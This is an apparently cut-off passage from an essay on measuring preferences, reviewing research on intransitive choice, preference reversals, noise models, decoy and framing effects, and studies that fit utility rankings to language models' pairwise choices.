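To find out whether a person has cyclic preferences, an elicitor has to ask that person repeatedly. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce cycles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Subjects saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, on which a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. Someone might therefore ignore the chances when comparing neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. But 7/24 and 11/24 look clearly different, so the same person might take the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. They would then choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and so on down to the fifth, but the fifth over the first.

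Eight people faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky had selected these eight from 18 students because they showed some tendency towards such cycles in a preliminary session, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are. Tversky designed it to show that cycles can be consistent and predictable, and concluded that they were, because the majority choices of several subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity in the expected direction.

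Majorities out of 20 are not very reliable, however. A fair coin flipped 20 times will split 12 to 8 or wider about half the time, and five gambles contain ten sets of three in which a cycle might appear by chance. Iverson and Falmagne re-analysed the data in 1985 and argued that the choices were compatible with transitive preferences plus noise.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised the more basic objection that a person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next, like the person with three moods, can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference.

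They proposed testing whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choice probabilities. Every such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality,

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

The earlier example with shares of 90%, 90% and 60% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. With five options or fewer, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. The triangle inequality test is stricter overall than weak stochastic transitivity. Only 4.8% of tables pass it, and these are the same tables that Si's differences between people can explain.

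Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, to a new experiment and to results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations about as often as a test with a 5% error rate would by chance. The 26 people in Ok and Tserenjigmid's re-analysis come from Tversky's experiment and the new one. Seven of them made choices that fitted a random utility model but violated moderate stochastic transitivity, and four of those seven also violated the weak version.

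Regenwetter and colleagues also criticised the common practice of counting cycles. Suppose someone's choices between every pair of 102 objects follow a ranking, except that they choose the worst object over the best. This reversal creates 100 cycles of three, one for each object in between. Choosing the worst over the third worst instead would create only one. In either case, changing one choice would make the person transitive, so the number of cycles is a poor measure of how close someone is to being transitive.

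The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but disagreed that the triangle inequality was the right way to test it. One problem is that cyclic preferences can pass this test. Suppose someone prefers apple to pear, pear to plum and plum to apple on half of all occasions, and has the opposite preferences on the other half. This person would choose each fruit half the time in every pair, which satisfies every condition on choice probabilities, even though their preferences never form a ranking.

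To detect such a person, the elicitor has to look at which answers occur together. Birnbaum preferred to ask each question at least twice in the same round and to use reversals within a round to estimate how often people slip. Suppose someone ranks the apple first, the pear second and the plum last, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The probability that they choose in a cycle, taking the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum and the plum over the apple, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. If they answer each question twice, the same cycle appears both times in less than 1% of rounds. Finding the repeated cycle in many rounds would be good evidence that it isn't due to slips. This method assumes that preferences stay the same within a round and that slips are independent, but not that the person's answers in different rounds are independent.

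Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many people predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity, though many others made transitive choices. In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna reported evidence of cyclic preferences using both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum replied that changing preferences combined with errors in choosing could explain their results.

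### Fast cycles

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used response times to try to tell whether cycles come from noise or from cyclic preferences. People tend to choose slowly when the options are close, which is also when mistakes are likely. So if cycles are mostly due to noise, they should usually involve at least one slow choice. If people really have cyclic preferences, there should be many cycles in which every choice is fast.

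They used the same two sets of lottery choices that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used to test their predictions. For each person, they called a pair fast if its average response time was below that person's median across all choices.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues' data | Kalenscher and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| possible cycles | 95 | 306 |
| violations of weak stochastic transitivity per person | 19.5 (20.6%) | 47.2 (15.4%) |
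| violations in which every choice was fast | 10.6 | 42.6 |
| share of violations in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |

If speed were unrelated to cycles, all the choices in a three-choice cycle would be fast only about one time in eight, and all the choices in a longer cycle would be fast even less often. So most of these cycles don't seem to result from hesitating between similar options.

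This comparison is only suggestive, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also extended the theorem from *Time Will Tell* to preferences that may be cyclic. They count a cycle as revealed only if the response times for each of its pairs show a preference in the cycle's direction, whatever the distribution of the noise. Every revealed cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, but a violation need not be a revealed cycle, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on how common revealed cycles are. They report that a substantial proportion of the violations are revealed cycles, and conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain them.

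In the most common cycles, people accept a series of small changes and then undo them all at once. For example, someone may repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then give up much of that chance to get the larger prize back. Tversky designed his gambles to produce the opposite cycle, in which people choose the larger prize when two gambles differ slightly and the better chance when they differ a lot.

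This is the strongest evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences, but it depends on the assumption that a faster choice means a larger difference in value. Someone who follows the rule "if the chances look alike, take the larger prize" can choose quickly because the rule is easy to apply, even if they care little about the extra 25 cents. The rule would produce the same cycle every time, so the cycle would not be a random error. But we might attribute it to a shortcut rather than a preference, and the person might want to change their answers if they saw the whole cycle.

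### How often people reverse an identical choice

When people face the same choice twice, they often answer differently. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. About a quarter of the answers changed, even though people could also say they were indifferent.

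Different patterns of choice can produce the same reversal rate, and the rate isn't the share of answers that were wrong. If people pick the less preferred lottery 15% of the time on every pair, their two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 25%. The rate would also be 25% if people always gave the same answer on half of the pairs and chose at random on the other half. In the first case, asking ten times and taking the majority would nearly always reveal the preferred lottery. In the second, it would add nothing for half of the pairs and produce an arbitrary answer for the rest. The elicitor has to ask about each pair more than twice to tell these cases apart.

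Moral choices are not much more stable. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. People answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, in a different order each time. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with large differences between people. Answers were less stable when people took longer or found the decision harder, which is consistent with close or difficult comparisons causing the reversals.

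Reversals can also come from ties, because someone who is indifferent between two options may reasonably choose one today and the other tomorrow. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. They made 15 menus from seven lotteries, including nine pairs, and presented each menu five times. People could also avoid choosing at a small expected cost, but few did. For about a quarter of the subjects, all 75 decisions fitted one complete and transitive preference relation. About half of this group had at least one tie between different lotteries, so some of their reversals were consistent with stable preferences.

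Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that anyone who treats every inconsistency as indifference will find indifference nearly everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore infer indifference only if it fits the person's other choices. If someone switches between lotteries A and B but always prefers A to C and C to B, then A and B can't be equally good.

### Paying for one choice at random

Experimenters usually want choices to have real consequences, since people may answer carelessly otherwise. But if people received everything they chose, their answer to one pair could depend on their answers to the others. A person who was going to receive all 136 of their chosen snacks, for example, might start choosing other snacks for variety once they had picked more KitKats than they wanted.

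The standard solution is to draw one question at random at the end and give people what they chose in that question. Suppose the first question offers an apple or a pear, the second offers a fig or a plum, and a coin toss decides which one counts. Someone who prefers the apple can't gain by choosing the pear, because that answer matters only if the first question is drawn, and then they would get the fruit they like less.

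*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) shows that people will answer truthfully when paid for one randomly drawn choice if their preferences are monotone. Before the draw, a person's answers form a package that yields the prize they chose in whichever question is drawn. Preferences are monotone if improving the prize for any question that could be drawn, while leaving the others the same, always makes the package better for that person. If experimenters assume nothing else about preferences, this is essentially the only payment scheme that guarantees truthful answers.

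Expected utility implies monotonicity, but people who violate expected utility may not satisfy it. Suppose someone would take $2,400 for certain over a 33/34 chance of $2,500 if this were the only question. Now suppose the experiment includes other questions, so this one has only a 34% chance of being drawn, and the person works out the overall odds. Their options from this question are then a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. If the rest of the draw pays nothing, this is the second choice in Allais's problem, in which many people choose the larger prize. Someone who does so would answer differently in the experiment than if this were the only question. This discrepancy doesn't arise if people consider each question as though it were the only one.

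The payment scheme also affects how we should interpret reversals. If an experimenter asks about the same two lotteries 20 times and pays out one randomly chosen answer, someone who chooses the first lottery 12 times and the second eight times has a 60% chance of playing the first and a 40% chance of playing the second. A person with stable, monotone preferences has no reason to mix their choices this way unless the lotteries are equally good. But someone who likes to hedge might prefer the mixture to either lottery alone.

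Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Deliberate Randomization*, found evidence that people randomize deliberately. They asked some questions several times in a row and told people in advance that the questions would repeat. Nobody could have forgotten their previous answer, and tastes were unlikely to change in a few seconds, yet a large majority gave different answers to the same question at least once. Fosgerau and Rehbeck mention a related experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck, in which people could choose mixtures of lotteries directly. The mixtures they chose were positively correlated with their choices when the same questions were repeated.

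If people randomise on purpose, a 60–40 split between two lotteries may be what they want, rather than a noisy measure of which lottery they prefer. More repetitions would measure the split more accurately, but an elicitor who treats the 40% as mistakes would conclude that the person always wants the first lottery. To find out whether they prefer the mixture, the elicitor can offer it as a third option. But deliberate mixing doesn't explain all reversals. Some of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects may have been indifferent, and people whose answers change between sessions two weeks apart may not remember what they chose before.

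### How repeating a question changes the chooser

Choice probabilities describe a chooser who stays the same throughout the questioning, but answering questions can change people. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the share of people whose choices fitted a strict ranking nearly doubled between the first and last rounds, to 57.5%. The share whose choices fitted expected utility also nearly doubled, to 40%. People also decided faster, although they received no feedback or new information.

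Memory alone can't explain this improvement. Someone who only repeated their earlier answers would also repeat their earlier cycles, so some people must have changed their answers and become more consistent. They may have come to understand the lotteries better or worked out what they wanted. Or they may have adopted a simple rule, such as always taking the safest lottery, which would make their choices faster and more consistent but wouldn't necessarily reflect their preferences better. People who did better on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to become consistent, which fits either explanation.

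An elicitor who pools all five rounds therefore combines answers from before and after the change. Using only the last round avoids this but assumes that the later choices are the ones that matter. The first round may be a better guide to what someone will do when they face a choice for the first time. *Does choice change preferences?* investigates whether merely choosing an option makes people like it more. It also notes that methods for recovering true preferences from variable choices assume that the process behind the variation is stable.

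Fatigue could have the opposite effect to learning. Tired people may pay less attention, or keep choosing whatever is on the left. Shuffling the questions stops fatigue from affecting the same pairs for everyone, but it doesn't remove the extra errors from each person's data.

People may repeat the answer they remember if a question comes back quickly, but their circumstances and tastes may have changed if it comes back after weeks. *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences* points out that Tversky kept the experiment within a fairly short period and controlled the context to limit such changes. Asking other questions between repetitions made earlier answers harder to remember, but also made the experiment longer and more tiring.

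Recording the order of the answers can reveal some of these changes. Someone who chooses the apple ten times and then the pear ten times has chosen each fruit half the time, as could someone who switches at random throughout, but only the first person's answers suggest a lasting change. The order doesn't show what caused it. The person may have grown tired of apples, learned something about pears, or stopped paying attention and started picking whichever fruit was nearer.

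## Experiments that change the wording, the method or the menu

Repeating a question can change the person answering it. Experimenters can also keep two options the same and vary how the question describes them, how people respond or what else is on the menu. If a single choice table described a person, none of these changes would affect which of the two options they preferred.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

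Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest win (the safer bet) and the other a lower chance of a larger win (the long shot). Three of the pairs were:

| Safer bet | Long shot |
|---|---|
| 99% to win $4, 1% to lose $1 | 33% to win $16, 67% to lose $2 |
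| 95% to win $2.50, 5% to lose $0.75 | 40% to win $8.50, 60% to lose $1.50 |
| 80% to win $4, 20% to lose $0.50 | 10% to win $40, 90% to lose $1 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6% of the time.

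Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this pattern. They thought that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. Adjusting too little hardly affects the price of a 99% chance of $4, but it makes a 33% chance of $16 seem worth too much. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safer bets 7 cents below.

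None of these bets was real, but 14 students in another experiment played theirs for money. The students set a selling price for each bet, and a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played it. The best strategy was therefore to state what the bet was truly worth to them. The students still reversed their preferences, and so did gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

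The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect had no bearing on economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. They designed their experiments to rule out as many of these as they could, and paid one group according to its decisions, but the reversals remained.

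| Experiment | Prices | Real bets | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 173 people | selling | no | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 66 people | buying | no | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 14 people | selling | yes | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, 44 people | selling | no | 56% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, 46 people | selling | yes | 70% | 13% |

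In Grether and Plott's experiment, reversals in the predicted direction made up 27% of all pairs without real money and 25% with it. The effect seems stronger with real money when reversals are counted as a share of safer-bet choices, but this is mostly because fewer people in the paid group chose the safer bet.

A reversal looks like a cycle because, if the long shot is as good as $6 and the safer bet is as good as $4, someone who takes the safer bet seems to rank $4 above $6. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman checked this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum, such as $5. Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles in choice. In about two-thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, naming a price above the fixed sum but choosing the sum over the bet. So most reversals show that filling in a table of pairwise choices from stated prices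 gives different entries from offering the pairs, not that the choices are inconsistent with each other.

### How noise alone can produce reversals

Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $100 at $40, so they prefer it to a sure $36. Both their stated valuations and the values that guide their choices vary normally around $40, with standard deviations of $4 and $16 respectively. They will value the gamble below $36 only 16% of the time, but choose the sure $36 over it 40% of the time. They seem more cautious when choosing, although their underlying preference is the same in both tasks. If the sure amount is $44, they will value the gamble below it 84% of the time but choose the sure amount only 60% of the time, so they seem more cautious when valuing.

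O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, examine how much this explanation can account for. They assume that each person has one true value for a lottery and that choices and valuations depart from it by different amounts of noise. The standard test for reversals compares the shares of people who favour the safer option under the two methods. It is a valid test of stable preferences if the noise is identical, but otherwise the shares can differ even when nobody's preferences change.

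Weaker assumptions lead to weaker predictions. If the noise is symmetric, each person must favour the same option more than half the time under both methods. People differ, so the share of a population favouring an option can still differ between the methods by up to 50 percentage points. If the noise is also unrelated to people's preferences, and those preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, the two shares must be on the same side of 50%.

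O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments. Most used pairs of bets like Lichtenstein and Slovic's, and nine compared a choice offered alone with the same choice as one row in a list. The researchers also applied the tests to 424 comparisons from two recent studies in which the same people both made choices and gave valuations.

| Prediction if preferences are stable | Rejected in earlier experiments | Rejected in recent comparisons |
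|---|---|---|
| the two shares are equal | 56% | 56% |
| both are on the same side of one half | 20% | 12% |
| they differ by at most 50 points | 3% | 0% |

Most of the experiments that seemed to show unstable preferences are therefore compatible with stable ones. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, for example, the students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time. The shares differ by 39 points, but 51% is too close to half to count as a majority choosing the safer bet.

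Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered noise as an explanation and rejected it. Their model had one error rate for choosing and another for pricing, and both were the same for everyone, whichever bet they really preferred. If p is the share of people who prefer the safer bet, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29 to fit the first experiment's results, but it can't be more than 0.25. A model in which people differ in how reliably they choose can fit the results much better. For example, 6% of people might always choose the safer bet and price it higher, while the other 94% prefer the long shot and price it higher 94% of the time, but choose it only 52% of the time.

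| Chose | Priced higher | Observed | This model |
|---|---|---|---|
| safer bet | safer bet | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| safer bet | long shot | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| long shot | safer bet | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| long shot | long shot | 45.9% | 45.9% |

The fit is almost perfect, so the reversal rate can't settle whether preferences are stable. But the model requires nearly everyone to choose almost at random, which is hard to believe. On a scale from 1 (a slight preference) to 4 (a very strong one), students who reversed rated their preference for the bet they had chosen at 3.1 on average. One student in the experiment with real bets chose the safer bet three times out of three, and each time priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 500 or more, according to an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic. (The experimenter had reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round, so these weren't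 three independent choices.)

Better evidence comes from the experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets. More people chose the safer bet when the long shot's possible loss was larger compared with the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but this didn't affect which bet they priced higher. More people priced the long shot higher when its possible win was relatively larger (0.55), but this didn't affect their choices (−0.03). Extra noise in choices could hide the effect of the possible win, but it would also hide the effect of the possible loss. Both results are much easier to explain if people weight the features of a bet differently when choosing and when pricing.

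### Tests that link each person's answers

The tests that compare only two shares can easily miss unstable preferences, because many combinations of shares are compatible with stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues could run stronger tests on the recent comparisons, which contain 68,448 choices, each linked to the same person's valuation.

One test starts with people whose valuation of a lottery is almost the same as the sure amount on offer. If that amount is well below the average valuation, these people have probably undervalued the lottery by chance, so they should choose the lottery more than half the time. Contrary to this prediction, 55% took the sure amount. When the sure amount is above the average valuation, by the same reasoning, most people should take it, and 63% did.

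Another test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, and estimates the average preference once from choices and once from valuations. The two estimates differed significantly in about 80% of the 84 datasets, but the direction varied. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing if the options were a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery, but less cautious when choosing if the lottery had three outcomes. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, there was no consistent difference.

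This is evidence against a single stable preference, but it depends on the tests' assumption that valuations are distributed symmetrically. They weren't, since the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean. Noise therefore explains much of what the older experiments seemed to show, but probably not all of it. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations from the same people, because neither method is clearly less biased.

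### Adding an option that hardly anyone wants

Someone choosing between a 20% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $6 might also be offered a 20% chance of $7. This third option is clearly worse than the first, but not clearly worse than the second, which has a smaller prize. Such an option is a decoy. Hardly anyone should choose it, but it may make the $10 lottery more attractive by comparison.

Someone who takes the $6 lottery from the pair and the $10 lottery from all three violates Sen's property α, though a single violation might be noise. An increase in the share of people who choose the $10 lottery when the third is added is harder to explain, because in a random utility model an added option can take choices away from the original two but can't make either more popular. A real decoy effect therefore rules out all such models, including Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's.

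Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982. They asked students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries and other goods, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by about nine percentage points on average.

Later attempts have had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described every attribute, but usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn got a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option dominates the decoy and don't already have a strong preference.

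The effect also occurs outside shopping. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found it in 2013 when people judged which of several rectangles was largest, a question with a correct answer. But in 2018 Mikhail Spektor and colleagues presented the rectangles differently and found that the decoy instead made the similar rectangle less popular. An elicitor therefore can't correct for decoys by subtracting nine points, because even the direction of the effect depends on how the options are presented.

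### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that had a one-third chance of saving all 600 but a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one that had a one-third chance that nobody would die but a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two pairs describe the same outcomes, but 72% took the certain option when the question was about lives saved, and only 22% when it was about deaths.

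The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect appeared again but was about half as large, with a standardised difference of about 0.6 instead of 1.1, or a gap of roughly 30 percentage points instead of 50.

But people may not have read the two versions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. If people read them this way, they were choosing between different options, just as Sam took wasabi for avocado. David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he put "exactly" before the numbers, but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found it with that change. Different readings may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

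If framing changes someone's choice, an elicitor who uses only one wording will get a table that looks complete and may have no cycles. The elicitor could not tell from that table that another wording would have produced a different one. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the wording as an ancillary condition and leave the two programmes unranked.

### Asking people whether they made a mistake

When Savage found a cycle among his own preferences, he reversed one of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity, independence and property α. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their payment. Participants then chose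 between lotteries that earlier experimenters had used to produce violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

People accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately absurd opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", only about 10% of the time. But people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't accepted it. When they saw that their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. The results varied greatly between rules.

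| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| property α | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| same choice when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| no dominated lotteries | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| a shared outcome makes no difference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

For transitivity, most people did what Savage did. But changing a choice after seeing a rule doesn't always mean the choice was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the part about independence online with 500 people. People who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and people who had accepted its absurd opposite changed theirs to fit that in 31% too. Some people may follow whatever rule they are shown.

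*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) re-analysed the original data and reported a new experiment with 451 people that focused on property α. It confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that they see only violations of property α and transitivity as mistakes. The paper suggests that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

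People may also have reasons for breaking a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives the following example, in which a random number from 1 to 100 determines the prize.

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of €30, but A has a 42% chance of €9 and B only a 38% chance, so A dominates B. But someone who takes A and sees the number 90 gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. They might deliberately take B to avoid regretting their choice. In a 1992 experiment with a similar pair, 42% of people took the dominated option.

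Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence might make the other rules look better, and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. They also let people revise all their choices, not just those that conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up following and accepting the rule, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and didn't accept it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional.

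The two experiments used different lotteries and different definitions, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often people's choices are mistakes in general. But together they suggest that an elicitor can't assume that a violation is or isn't a mistake. It helps to show people the conflict and ask them about it, provided that keeping the original choice is as easy as changing it.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

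Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the method of asking affects what they construct. On this view, people may have no ranking of two bets until they have to choose between them or price them. Plott proposed the opposite in 1996. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but don't immediately know how to act on them, so their early answers may be biased. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want.

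Construction best explains why possible wins affected prices while possible losses affected choices. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that the value of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." They tried to persuade 11 students to remove their reversals, and two refused even after hearing how a trader could exploit them. Construction also naturally explains decoy and framing effects, since people without an existing ranking must use whatever the menu or wording suggests.

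The discovered preference view best explains why people correct some of their choices. If someone notices an intransitive cycle in their choices and removes it, their first answers probably didn't express what they wanted. Market experiments also support this view. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions with feedback. Collins and James (2015) note that this made preference reversals less common, although reversals had survived the variations that Grether and Plott tried.

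The intentional violations that Herweg and colleagues found don't clearly favour either view, because someone who always avoids regret may have a stable preference that expected utility theory excludes. O'Donoghue and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Their tests can show that choices and valuations reflect different preferences, but not whether one method is biased or whether there is no fixed preference for either method to measure.

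A better test is whether people who gain experience in different ways end up with the same preferences, as they should if they are discovering what they already want. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that in some repeated auctions, people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Reversals could disappear in such an auction because people had learned the market price, even if they were no closer to knowing what the bet was worth to them.

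## Language models as choosers: nearly complete tables

People get tired when an elicitor asks them about every pair, and their later answers depend on their earlier ones. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and if each question starts a new conversation, it has no record of its previous answers. The full experiment is therefore nearly practical.

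A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It gives every possible next token a score, then draws one with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). The temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel errors, so a forced choice between the answers "A" and "B" follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0.

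If the elicitor can see the model's scores for the options, one question reveals a choice probability that would take hundreds of repetitions to estimate with a person. But the probability depends on the temperature the elicitor chose, so we can't infer strength of preference from a probability of 73% without knowing the temperature.

The formula doesn't guarantee a consistent table either. Each score belongs to an answer to one particular question, so the apple's score against a pear need not agree with its score against a plum. Experiments have to show whether the table fits a ranking, whether it stays the same when the order or wording changes, and whether it predicts what the model does when nobody is offering it pairs. A positive result on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

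### Five hundred states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Since 500 states make 124,750 pairs, they used an adaptive procedure to pick the pairs likely to be most informative. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each state has its own average utility and amount of noise.

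Larger models had fewer cycles in their choices among random sets of three outcomes. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sets, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. For larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better, and the utilities of lotteries were closer to the average utility of their prizes. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

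A cycle rate below 1% is good evidence that one ranking describes most of a model's majority choices. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because three outcomes picked at random will often include some that are far apart and easy to rank. Combining the two orders can also hide a bias toward one answer position, since a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time and so appears indifferent in the combined table.

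The most widely alarming results were exchange rates. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues got such figures by fitting a curve to each country,

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b,

and finding the numbers of people that gave equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b / a). A model that pays little attention to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight lean towards one country produces an enormous exchange rate. A ratio of ten to one therefore means that the model's lean towards Japan is as large as its response to a tenfold increase in lives saved. It may be a large lean or a small response.

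Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, changing one feature so that each version was better than the last. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version to that alternative. They kept 100 sets of seven after GPT-5.5 had confirmed the intended order, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A set passes against an alternative if the model chooses each version over that alternative at least as often as it chooses any worse version.

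| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

"Reasoning" here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. It helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best in both columns, which is evidence that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale, although three models from one family are too few to settle the question.

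The test is strict because each set has six steps from one version to the next, and a dip at any of them fails the whole set. If dips were independent, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would pass about 74% of sets. GPT-5.4 Mini's result with reasoning is therefore compatible with fairly orderly preferences with occasional faults. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Nano's 25% pass rate without reasoning would mean a dip at about one step in five, which is much harder to attribute to occasional faults.

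### One ranking or several

An adaptive procedure leaves most pairs unasked, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models about every pair in four sets of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per set. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared several times in each combination of four wordings and two orders, with random letters as labels for the options. The final runs took about 251 hours of computing on graphics processors.

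They wanted to know whether one ranking with noise could explain the answers. Their test works as follows:

- Order the items by their average share of wins, and look at every set of three.
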